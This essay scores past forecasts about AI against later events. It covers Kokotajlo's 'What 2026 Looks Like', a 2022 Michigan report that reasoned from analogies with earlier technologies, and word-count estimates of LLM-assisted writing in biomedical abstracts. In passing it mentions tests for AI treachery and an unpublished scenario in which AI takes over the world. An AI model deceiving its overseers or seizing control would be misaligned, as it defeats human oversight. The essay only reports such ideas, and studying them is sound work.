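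How Spicer chose the marks matters more than the arithmetic. Spicer graded the claims alone in about an hour, spending less than two minutes on each and relying mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. Lifland, who didn't check every mark, was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on "AI 2027". Spicer also asked a language model to extract predictions from the essay, and it found two valid ones that Spicer had missed.

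Other readers judged some of the claims differently. Spicer thought the claim that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 was among the most impressive in the essay. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Spicer thought the forecast of fading excitement in 2024 was one of the worst, while another reader considered it exactly right. Such claims are too vague for graders to agree on unless they first define "substantially bigger" or "fade".

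Accuracy fell from seven of nine claims right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Spicer's impression was that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society. In one technical claim, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, the same figure as the research group Epoch AI's central estimate in June 2024.

Spicer multiplied correctness by difficulty and gave the essay an average of 3.37 out of 10, compared with 2.50 for Isaac Asimov in Arb's study. Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the higher score doesn't make Kokotajlo the better forecaster.

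### Kokotajlo's review of his own forecast

By early 2026, Kokotajlo thought events had followed his story more closely than he had expected. He told Collier that he had reasoned from the models of 2021 to the obvious next steps. A program that predicts text can become a chatbot, a chatbot can write out its reasoning before it answers, and several such programs can work together. He had the order right, and thought he "kind of got lucky" with the years. The year-by-year format may also have influenced the dates. One reader of the essay suspected that someone who wrote a chapter for every second year would tell much the same story at half the speed.

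The financial forecast was also fairly accurate. Collier noted that by the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of more than $2 billion a year, against training costs of $100 million or more. But recovering training costs is easier than making a profit, because companies also have to pay for research and for running the models.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. Collier wondered if people who expect rapid progress in AI generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo rejected this, pointing out that he had not predicted robots everywhere. He thought that, if anything, he had slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. He had written of hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and he put the real number in the billions. His estimate is higher than the number of ChatGPT users OpenAI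 reported in 2025.

He said of propaganda, "I think I basically missed this." In 2021 he thought many technology companies were on the political left and were moderating their platforms accordingly. He expected them to do more of this with better tools, and conservatives to leave and build their own platforms. Instead, that kind of moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. Collier added that developers had struggled to give a model a political slant, apparently because all models are trained on similar texts and so tend towards similar views.

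He then partly took the admission back. He said a company that wanted to manipulate its users would do it too subtly for outsiders to notice, so the effect could be as large as he had feared or close to nothing. That argument holds for hidden manipulation but not for the forecast, because the story described a public disaster that nobody could have overlooked, with separate internets and governments unable to act.

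### Scoring 2025 and 2026

Spicer stopped at 2024. The table applies the same four verdicts as before to the main claims for the two remaining years.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: running models for longer matters more than size | Developers trained models to reason at length before answering | Right | |
| 2025: AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's program Cicero did well against people in 2022 | Partly right | Date |
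| 2025: tests for treachery give confusing results | Researchers ran many such tests and argued about them | Right | |
| 2026: AI assistants do useful work | Agents write programs, search the web and complete long tasks | Right | |
| 2026: assistants play video games with their users | This never became an important product | Wrong | Size |
| 2026: hundreds of millions use chatbots regularly | ChatGPT alone had passed that level in 2025 | Right | |
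| 2026: chips are scarce | The shortage had got worse, especially for fast memory chips | Right | |
| 2026: AI has not accelerated world economic growth | Full figures for the year do not exist yet | Not scorable | No measurement yet |
| 2026: chatbots talk about their feelings and demand justice | Companies gave their chatbots very different personalities | Partly right | Size |
| 2026: AI propaganda transforms politics | Campaigns used much more AI, with no proven effect on that scale | Partly right | Size |
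| 2026: the internet splits into political territories | Some partisan platforms grew, but most people still share the big ones | Wrong | Size |

The verdict on model size rests on limited evidence because companies keep their training runs secret. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, estimates that no leading company carried out a substantially larger run in 2025 than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, but stresses that this estimate could be wrong.

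Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league, but its opponents didn't know they were playing against a machine. Kokotajlo recalled that Meta feared they would trick Cicero into giving up its resources if they knew. Diplomacy also had a larger role in the story, where companies build working assistants by training language models on games. In reality, companies trained them on problems in mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo had not considered that processing video is expensive and that few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft. General models were still slow players in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the children's game *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

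Chips were scarce in 2026, as in the story. Collier noted early that year that the shortage had intensified, especially for high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that AI chips use. But in the story, one shortage eased from 2024 and a new one began in 2026, whereas the real shortage never eased.

In 2021 Kokotajlo expected companies to train their chatbots to deny having feelings, and then to give in because customers found this dull. In October 2023 he predicted instead that they would not give in, reasoning that a few big companies controlled the best models and could ignore such complaints. By 2026 flat denials had become less common, and Anthropic was deliberately not training Claude to say that it has no feelings. The original forecast was therefore more accurate than the revision, although customers may have had little to do with the change, as Collier thought Anthropic had acted out of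 conviction.

Spicer's impression that the technical claims did better also fits these two years, although Kokotajlo was right about several social effects that depended only on individual users, such as people treating chatbots as friends. He did worst on predictions that required companies, churches or political parties to build something large and new. This is only a tendency, since he was roughly right about how much companies would spend on training.

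The story also leaves out a major development, original scientific work by AI. Its AI of 2026 runs errands and keeps people company, whereas real language models were proving new theorems by then. Spicer had already noticed that the earlier chapters underestimated the technology.

### Method, knowledge and luck

"What 2026 Looks Like" was accurate mainly because its author knew the subject well. A good method could also have helped, and readers may be remembering one success among many attempts.

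The method alone can't explain much, because other people used it with poor results. Kokotajlo's group later held a public scenario contest and received about 15 entries, most of which he considered weak. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. But Kokotajlo was judging how plausible the entries were, and nobody has yet checked them against events.

Research on related methods is mixed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts imagine several detailed futures, an exercise that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Econlib (2006) describes the result as an exception to Tetlock's main finding, that open-minded experts forecast better than those devoted to one big theory. In a seminar published by Edge, Tetlock explained that adding detail to a story makes it feel more convincing but less probable, and that scenarios can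 lead people to overestimate an outcome's probability.

But training in a form of scenario thinking has also improved forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. One group trained some forecasters to develop scenarios and others to reason about probability, each for less than an hour a year. Each kind of training improved accuracy by around 10%, as measured by the Brier score, according to Collins in *Better forecasting*. The forecasters trained in scenarios learned to question their assumptions and consider best and worst cases, but they still had to give a probability at the end. Nobody has run a similar experiment on year-by-year stories.

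The case for knowledge is stronger. Kokotajlo had followed AI for years in order to forecast it. He told Sun that "probably dozens of people" could have written an equally accurate scenario, but they were busy building the technology or trying to make it safe. He also recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic found the essay about right when it appeared. One reader who spent half an hour on the same exercise correctly predicted that models would be able to pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam in 2023. If many insiders already agreed with Kokotajlo, Spicer's difficulty marks may be too high, because a claim that amazed the public could have been a common view among specialists. The essay would then be better evidence of how much those specialists knew than of Kokotajlo's own talent.

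Luck is harder to rule out. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang showed in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct forecast of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who predicts a crash every quarter will eventually be right when careful forecasters are wrong. Denrell and Fang studied three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had become famous for going against the consensus made the worst forecasts over the long run.

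Kokotajlo made dozens of predictions, and many were restrained, which weakens this objection. He predicted, for example, that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth and that models would stop getting bigger for a while. Optimism alone would not have produced those predictions, and optimistic forecasts are often wrong even over short periods. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%.

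Even so, many of his correct claims follow from a single prediction, that language models would keep improving and that people would pay for them. Once that came true, the hype, the revenue and the start-ups were all likely, so his correct claims are not dozens of separate successes.

The strength of the selection effect also depends on how many people wrote scenarios. If each of *N* scenarios has a probability *q* of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. When *q* is 1%, that chance is 18% for 20 scenarios and 63% for 100. Few people wrote detailed, dated scenarios about AI in 2021. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) lists only two small workshops, and says it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of stories. With so few scenarios, luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may well explain some of the dates.

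Readers have also graded only the tamer part of what Kokotajlo expected. He promised a sequel about 2027 and later years but did not publish it, and he has since said that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027.

A fair test would need a set of scenarios collected before the events and then graded in full. Kokotajlo came close to creating one at later exercises, where he gave participants three hours to write a scenario and then taped all the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast AI advanced in them. He can't publish them because the participants had agreed to keep the discussion confidential.

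## The University of Michigan report of 2022: forecasting from earlier technologies

Kokotajlo extrapolated from the technology of 2021, one year at a time. *What's in the Chatterbox?*, a seven-author report published by the University of Michigan in April 2022, instead inferred how people would respond to language models from how they had responded to typewriters, motorways, genetic tests and dozens of other technologies. It is the fullest attempt to apply anticipatory governance to language models.

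### The analogical case study method

Historians and sociologists of technology have found that societies develop and respond to new technologies in recurring patterns. Okerlund and colleagues therefore hypothesised that anyone who knows how people managed earlier technologies can anticipate how they will manage the next one. Their research group had already used this method to study facial recognition in schools and vaccine hesitancy, according to the University of Michigan's *New language-learning algorithms risk reinforcing inequalities, social fragmentation, per U-M study* (2022).

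The whole team, including students, began work in May 2021 with training in this history. They read speculative fiction by N. K. Jemisin to stimulate their imaginations, then reviewed what others had written about the likely effects of language models. They found little, and nearly all of it came from language-processing researchers and journalists.

The team then brainstormed two types of analogy. Some earlier technologies had a similar function to language models, because they processed large amounts of data, often to make predictions. Others had effects like those people expected from language models, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. Team members researched the cases, presented them to one another, discussed the implications and drew up a further list. They repeated this until they were confident they had found every implication they could anticipate.

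The report grouped its results into six broad implications, three about how companies build language models and three about how the models are used. It predicted that companies building the models would worsen environmental injustice, increase the demand for personal data, and push the models quickly into trusted institutions. Use of the models would reinforce inequality, reorganise work and expertise, and fragment society. A final chapter applied the findings to scientific research.

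The spirometer, a device that measures lung function, is one of the report's best analogies because it shows how a harm could arise. Its software has a built-in assumption that Black people naturally have weaker lungs, a belief that goes back to slavery. Most people who operate the device don't know about it. In 1999 an insulation manufacturer facing claims for asbestos disease used this assumption to demand that Black employees prove more severe illness than their white colleagues. Okerlund and colleagues inferred that a model trained on old medical papers could repeat such errors in its advice, and that its apparent objectivity would hide them.

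The method is much weaker at showing how likely a harm is. The team chose many cases because they had caused harms that people already expected from language models. Suppose 50 past building programmes resembled the construction of data centres, and 10 of them displaced people from their homes. A team that looks for cases of displacement will study those 10 and find it in all of them, although the true rate is one in five. Reference class forecasting, a related technique, avoids this by collecting all the comparable cases first and then counting the outcomes. Okerlund and colleagues did not count outcomes this way, even for the forecasts they stated without hedging.

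### Typewriters and the proof of authorship

Before the typewriter, people trusted a document partly because an expert could examine the handwriting. Typed pages removed that check, and forgeries and fraudulent deals followed. Document examiners became a new kind of specialist, able to link a page to a particular typewriter from its alignment, spacing, ribbon and variations in the type. Okerlund and colleagues expected language models to create the same kind of doubt about who had written a text, and they imagined a similar new profession.

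The Michigan team also drew on a more recent case, Turnitin, a program that many universities use to compare students' essays with a large database of earlier essays and reference works. Other businesses responded by helping students evade it. The team forecast the same contest over machine-written essays, with companies making money on both sides and suspicion becoming widespread in the long run.

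In education this happened quickly. Turnitin added an AI detector in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. Other companies sold "humanizers", programs that reword machine-written text to get it past detectors. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce withheld a class's grades after asking ChatGPT whether it had written the students' essays. ChatGPT has no way to determine this. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector that August, partly because of the risk of false accusations.

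The suspicion fell more heavily on non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven early detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of them as AI-written. Detectors have since improved, and in 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial one made almost no errors on longer passages. But accused students rarely know which detector their university used or how reliable it is.

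Professional writers have also begun to look for ways to prove their authorship. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, which relies on the author's word rather than on an examination of the text.

The forecast was right about the direction of change, though nobody has measured how suspicious readers in general have become. It relied mainly on the analogy with plagiarism software. The analogy with typewriters was less exact, because an examiner could rely on the worn letters and other defects of one machine, while millions of people use the same language model and it words its answers differently each time. Google has added a statistical watermark to text from its Gemini models, which works a little like a deliberate defect in the type, but it can't identify text from other companies' models, and thorough rewriting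 can remove it.

### Genetic counsellors and the harder part of the job

For most of the twentieth century, a family worried about an inherited disease went to a geneticist or genetic counsellor at a specialised clinic. The counsellor studied the family's history, estimated the risk and helped them make decisions about marriage and children. By the end of the century, companies were selling genetic tests directly to the public at much lower prices. Counsellors kept their jobs but tended to see the complex and distressing cases. Ordinary doctors and patients had to interpret many of the simpler results without training.

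Okerlund and colleagues found the same pattern in supermarkets. Self-checkout machines did not make cashiers obsolete, but the cashiers who supervise them deal mostly with customers who are already annoyed. The team concluded that language models would transform most occupations instead of replacing them. The models would take over routine tasks and leave people with the more difficult, stressful or dangerous work.

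The evidence from customer service is mixed. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. This fits the story of the genetic counsellors. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at another company and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies made the job more pleasant. The workers solved 15% more problems an hour on average, and customers became politer and asked for a manager less often. The results may differ because this assistant helped workers with every conversation, while Klarna's chatbot took over the easy ones.

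The analogy also gave no reason to expect that beginners might lose work. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring, may explain part of the fall. If AI is responsible, this could be partly because many professions train beginners on routine tasks. Genetic counsellors had learned their profession in graduate school, so cheap tests did not take away their training.

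The forecast about work was partly right. Jobs have changed as it predicted in some places, but the evidence doesn't show that most people's work has become harder or riskier.

### Verdicts on the other forecasts

| Forecast | Verdict | What failed | Basis of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large companies will dominate development | Right | | Already common |
| Data centres will displace and burden poorer communities | Partly right | Size | Local disputes, motorways |
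| Authorities will treat protest against data centres as a crime | Wrong | Direction | Oil and gas pipelines |
| Content moderation jobs will vanish | Partly right | Size | No analogy given |
| Workers will resist | Right | | Luddites, cashiers |
| Publishers will build their own models | Partly right | Actor | Monsanto, Myriad Genetics |
| Publishers are unlikely to sell their texts to AI companies | Wrong | Direction | Assumption about what a sale gives away |
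| Open access will suffer | Not scorable | No measure isolates AI's effect | Monsanto, Myriad Genetics |
| Translation will be poor | Wrong for major languages | Direction | Assumption about training data |
| English will gain in science | Not scorable | No measure isolates AI's effect | Scientific journals, world's fairs |

### A few large companies

Okerlund and colleagues wrote that only a handful of large technology companies could afford to develop language models. They also expected that open alternatives would reinforce those companies' priorities, because the same investors and computing firms supported them.

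Since the report came out, a few American and Chinese companies have built the strongest models. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was not on the report's list of major developers, and neither it nor OpenAI was a technology giant in 2022. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google.

Access to the models spread much more widely than the ability to build them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, improved quickly after Meta released LLaMA in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best released model on many tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the price of the chips. A university that could never train such a model can now adapt one for its own purposes. The Michigan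 report expected competition from volunteers such as EleutherAI, but most of it came from other companies.

The forecast was right, but it was easy to make and did not require an analogy to earlier technologies. It described the industry as it already was in 2022, and the report cited several earlier papers that made the same argument.

### Data centres and their neighbours

The forecast about data centres relied much more on history. American motorway construction displaced about 32,400 families a year in the early 1960s, many of them Black or immigrant families whose neighbourhoods planners had labelled "blighted". Okerlund and colleagues expected technology companies to look for cheap land in the same way and displace poor residents. They expected those who stayed to face water shortages, higher electricity bills and pollution from backup generators.

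Some of these disputes had already begun. In the small town of Quincy, Washington, Microsoft and Yahoo together used 41.8 megawatts of electricity, more than four times as much as all the town's homes and small businesses combined. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google treated its water use as a trade secret. According to the report, a medium-sized data centre needs 360,000 gallons of water a day. That would supply about 3,400 residents of Ann Arbor, where the university is, based on the report's figures for the city's total water use.

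Later events confirmed many of these predicted burdens. In December 2022, after a legal dispute with a newspaper, The Dalles released records showing that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a huge data centre in south-west Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and ran gas turbines there without air permits. Civil rights and environmental groups responded with a legal challenge.

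But data centres are not usually built in poor neighbourhoods. The world's largest cluster is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the United States. Developers often build on farmland or industrial sites, and there is no sign that they have displaced people on the scale that motorways did. Higher electricity bills also affect people who live nowhere near a data centre. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market that covers all or part of 13 eastern states, attributed $9.3 billion of the increase in one year's capacity costs to data centres. Poorer households feel such increases most, wherever they live.

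The team based a bolder forecast on oil and gas pipelines. More than a dozen American states had passed laws imposing harsher penalties for protests near "critical infrastructure". In 2018 the company building a pipeline in Louisiana had three people arrested while they were watching the work from a canoe and a kayak, though prosecutors later dropped the charges. Okerlund and colleagues expected the US government to classify data centres as critical infrastructure too. They wrote that the authorities would treat attempted protests as criminal offences, and that residents' concerns would have little influence on where companies chose to build.

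Opponents of data centres have often won. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents objected to how much water and power it would use. Britain did classify data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but mainly to give them government help with cyberattacks and power cuts. Police have arrested a few opponents at public meetings, but this is far from the general suppression the report describes.

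The analogy failed because data centres need a different kind of permission. A pipeline company can often get government approval for the whole route and then force landowners to sell access, whereas a data centre usually needs zoning approval from an elected local council. Its opponents also include homeowners and farmers of both parties, who have more political influence than the communities in most of the report's cases. The forecasts drawn from analogies were least accurate where they went beyond existing news reports, on mass displacement and the punishment of protesters.

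### Moderators, strikers and blame

The report's summary includes a forecast that language models would "completely eliminate" work such as content moderation, the checking of social media posts for abuse. The main text doesn't repeat this forecast or include a case to support it, and instead uses moderators as an example of new work that a technology creates. Social media companies kept the well-paid policy jobs in rich countries and sent the disturbing material to poorly paid workers in countries such as India and the Philippines. Okerlund and colleagues expected language models to divide work in a similar way.

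The main text was more accurate than the summary. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter. That work had ended by early 2022, before the Michigan report appeared, so the team had correctly inferred something the companies had not made public. Platforms also replaced some moderators with AI, which was one reason TikTok put several hundred jobs at risk in Britain in August 2025. But the big platforms still used human moderators, so the forecast that such work would vanish was only partly right.

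The forecast that workers would resist came true within about a year. Okerlund and colleagues pointed to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in the nineteenth century, and to modern campaigns against supermarkets without cashiers. They thought unions would act first. In May 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers began a 148-day strike, with AI as one of their main concerns besides pay. The resulting contract let writers use AI but barred studios from requiring it. Video game performers then struck for almost a year from July 2024, mainly over digital copies of their voices and movements.

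Most people who knew the history of automation would have expected some resistance, so the team deserves little credit for predicting it. They deserve more for expecting highly skilled workers to be among those affected. They also suggested that consumers might join the resistance because machines don't pay income tax, just as some shoppers had resisted self-checkouts for that reason, but lost tax revenue has played little part in protests against AI.

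In one of the report's more original forecasts, Okerlund and colleagues compared AI developers to Boeing and expected them to blame users for a problem until it became too big to ignore. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing suggested that the pilots were at fault, although it had installed new flight-control software without properly telling pilots about it. It redesigned the system only after a second crash. In November 2025, OpenAI responded to a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself by arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The company had by then added parental controls, so it was correcting the product while denying responsibility. OpenAI's response closely resembles Boeing's, though one lawsuit can't establish a pattern.

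### Publishers as sellers

Academic publishers own most of the recent research articles and charge high prices for subscriptions. Okerlund and colleagues expected publishers to build language models from these articles and sell them to universities along with the journals, which would protect the publishers' monopoly. They thought publishers were "less likely" to sell the articles to large technology companies, because doing so would make them "essentially available to everyone".

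Shobita Parthasarathy, who directed the research, took a slightly more flexible view in an interview that *Nature* published the same week and Scientific American reprinted as *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science*. She accepted that publishers "might strike licensing deals" but thought they would probably try to keep control. She also guessed that they would adapt general models rather than build their own from scratch.

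The licensing deals came two years later. In May 2024 Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, announced an agreement that gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. By that summer Informa expected over $75 million from AI deals that year. Some academics learned only from the news that their books and articles were part of the Microsoft deal.

In September 2024 Wiley said that technology companies mainly wanted its books, not its research, though this could change, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Wraps Up Divestiture Program, Looks at AI Opportunities* (2024). The forecast concerned scientific articles, so it was not yet clearly wrong. A year later Wiley's research division recorded $16 million of AI licensing revenue in one quarter, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Touts AI Strengths in First Quarter Report* (2025). That was nearly 6% of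 the division's sales and roughly equal to its entire growth over the previous year.

Licensing is still a small part of Wiley's business. Its chief executive, Matthew Kissner, said in the *Q4 2026 John Wiley & Sons Inc Earnings Call* that AI revenue rose from $40 million to $49 million in the year to April 2026. That was about 3% of the $1,677 million in total revenue that the company reported in *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth*.

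The team's historical comparison explains part of the mistake. Myriad Genetics lost its American monopoly on testing for two breast cancer genes in 2013, but it kept its advantage because rivals could not match its private database of genetic variants and what they meant for patients. Publishers can't keep their articles secret as Myriad did its data, because thousands of universities already have copies and AI companies have also trained models on pirated collections. A model trained on an article also doesn't replace it, because researchers still need the exact text, data and figures. Publishers could therefore sell both training rights and subscriptions.

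Publishers developed their own AI products, but mostly with other companies' models. In January 2024, Elsevier launched Scopus AI, which answers questions by finding abstracts in its Scopus database and having an OpenAI model summarise them. Elsevier sells it as an add-on to a Scopus subscription, which is close to the bundling the report predicted. Parthasarathy's remark about adapting general models was more accurate than the report.

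The report also assumed that publishers' models would attract scientists because public models would contain older knowledge. That was reasonable in 2022, when a model could draw only on its training data. Later models could search the web and outside databases while answering, so a publisher could offer its articles through a general assistant that scientists already used. In 2025, Wiley partnered with Anthropic to bring AI into scholarly research.

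Okerlund and colleagues correctly expected the largest publishers to gain power, but they had not considered that some of it would come from licensing other publishers' content to AI companies. Wiley's $20 million project for a large technology company in 2025 included content from other publishers, and Wiley has since launched Nexus, a service that licenses content on their behalf. A small publisher may now depend on a much larger competitor to reach AI companies. Wiley has also bought Emerald Publishing, partly for what Kissner called a "proprietary content advantage" in AI, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails 'breakout year'*.

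### Open access

Okerlund and colleagues feared that publishers would use AI to weaken open access, which lets anyone read research articles without paying. A publisher might require a university to buy all its journals in order to use its language model, just as Monsanto had developed "terminator" genes to stop farmers from replanting their seeds. Universities that had been cancelling subscriptions would then have to keep them. Scientists would respond by building their own models, but would struggle to collect enough recent text.

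There is little evidence that this has happened. Elsevier's tools may give universities another reason to keep subscribing, but nobody has measured how many subscriptions the tools have saved. Authors and publishers also made articles free to read for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the rules of research funders. The forecast can't be scored without a way to separate these influences.

The report's forecast about scientists' own models is easier to check, and it was too pessimistic. In 2024 the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions using 45 million open-access papers. In the developers' tests, experts preferred answers from its small, freely available model to those from human specialists about half the time. As the Michigan team had warned, OpenScholar still can't search the full text of papers behind a paywall.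 The team also said such projects would need government money, and in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for open models for science.

AI has harmed open access in a way the report did not foresee. Companies send automated programs to copy text from free archives, often so many at once that the archives slow down or fail. In a 2025 survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, more than 90% of the archives that replied had encountered such aggressive programs, usually more than once a week. Only 66 archives replied, and those with problems had more reason to answer. But the programs do harm institutions that give their content away, while Wiley and Taylor & Francis charge for theirs.

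### Translation and the position of English

The translation forecast was the report's clearest technical mistake. Okerlund and colleagues wrote that language models were unlikely to meet translation goals, even between English and Chinese. They predicted that scientists in other countries would try the models for translation, find the results full of errors and stop using them.

By 2024 language models were among the best translation systems. In that year's contest at the Conference on Machine Translation, human judges placed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for nine of 11 language pairs. The organisers still warned that translation was not a solved problem, and translating specialised legal or medical text without a human check remains risky. But the researchers who were expected to give up on machine translation now use it routinely.

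The team had reasoned from the mix of languages in the training data. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's data were English, so they expected other languages to suffer. But the amount of text matters as well as the proportion:

Text in a language = its share of the data × the total amount of data

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion. A language that made up 0.5% of the training data for both would have gone from 1.5 billion tokens to 75 billion. Models can also apply much of what they learn in one language to another. Okerlund and colleagues knew that models were growing about tenfold a year and wrote that they anticipated larger ones with unknown abilities, but they did not apply that expectation to translation. Their mistake here was to treat a weakness of the 2022 models as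 permanent, rather than to rely on a misleading historical analogy.

The report's concern for small languages has held up better. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that some small languages' Wikipedia editions were full of faulty machine translations, added by people who didn't speak the languages. Models then learn from these pages, which can make later translations worse. The volunteer who ran the Greenlandic edition asked for it to be closed because speakers of Greenlandic had written almost none of its articles. This supports the claim that language models serve small languages badly, but it would take decades to establish whether they are speeding up the extinction of such languages, as the report forecast.

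The report also warned that cheap translation could reduce other kinds of help. It drew an analogy with the cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives some deaf people partial hearing. Deaf activists feared that the public would regard the implant as a cure and stop paying for interpreters and schools. Okerlund and colleagues thought that language models could have the same effect on people who need interpreters in hospitals and courts. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice advised federal agencies to reduce non-essential services in other languages and to consider machine translation where they still needed it. The direct cause was a presidential order that made English the official language, so AI at most made the cuts easier to defend.

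Okerlund and colleagues expected language models to strengthen English in science, and with it the priorities of Britain and the United States. Models can also weaken the position of English, for example by letting a researcher in Brazil read a Japanese paper in Portuguese. English was already so dominant in journals that a further gain would be hard to detect. The best single piece of evidence supports the forecast. Since February 2026, the preprint server arXiv has required authors who write in another language to supply a full English translation, which they may produce with software. However, the report expected English to gain because translation would be poor, and in this case good translation made it easier to require English.

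## Forecasts about how papers are written, cited and reviewed

In the Michigan report's chapter on science, Okerlund and colleagues also thought scientists might let LLMs write the generic parts of papers, and expected some who were not native English speakers to publish more. Journals would need conventions for documenting such use. They expected more articles that reported mere correlations, and fewer citations, which would become even more concentrated on famous papers. Editors short of reviewers would try LLMs, but the reviews would be conservative and scientists would distrust them. Fields that study texts, such as the digital humanities, would change most.

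The experts at Stanford's workshop on GPT-3 were more reluctant to forecast because the model had so many possible uses, according to Lynch. But they discussed a law that would require people to disclose when AI had produced a piece of media.

### Measuring LLM use from word counts

Across a million abstracts, LLM use leaves clear signs, because models use certain words far more often than scientists used to. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed an idea from studies of the pandemic, which estimated deaths from COVID-19 by comparing all deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They took 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained a given word. They then extended the trend from 2021 and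 2022 to 2024:

Excess = observed share − expected share

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so that is roughly 78,000 extra abstracts. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is so rare that its excess indicates fewer LLM-edited abstracts than the excess for "potential" does.

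Kobak and colleagues got a higher figure by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a list of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate list of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers.

New topics also change the words scientists use, but they mostly add nouns. The words that surged in 2024 had little to do with any subject, and 80% of them were verbs or adjectives. From 2013 to 2019, no single word had an excess above one point. In 2021, four words connected with COVID-19 had a combined excess of 6.9 points.

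The figure is a lower bound for two reasons. It leaves out edited abstracts that contain none of the listed words, and it leaves out those whose authors would have used one of the words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the second problem. Suppose people use a word in a share *e* of their papers, LLM-edited papers contain it with frequency *m*, and a share *b* of all papers are LLM-edited. The observed share *o* is then:

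*o* = (1 − *b*) × *e* + *b* × *m*

Nobody knows *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* must be at least (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 points, but the corrected bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. With a long enough list of words, almost every edited paper contains at least one of them, so *m* is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share.

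Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 89% of those published in December 2025 showed signs of LLM use. One edited paragraph is enough for a paper to count, so this is not the share of text that LLMs wrote. Among random passages of about 255 words from the main text, 40% showed signs of LLM use.

The weakest part of the method is the expected share, which by 2025 depends on a trend line that ends in 2022. Scientists may have picked up the models' style without using them, or learned to delete the most notorious words. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) that use of "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. But surveys give results similar to the method's. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of researchers said they used LLMs to help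 them write.

### The generic parts of a paper

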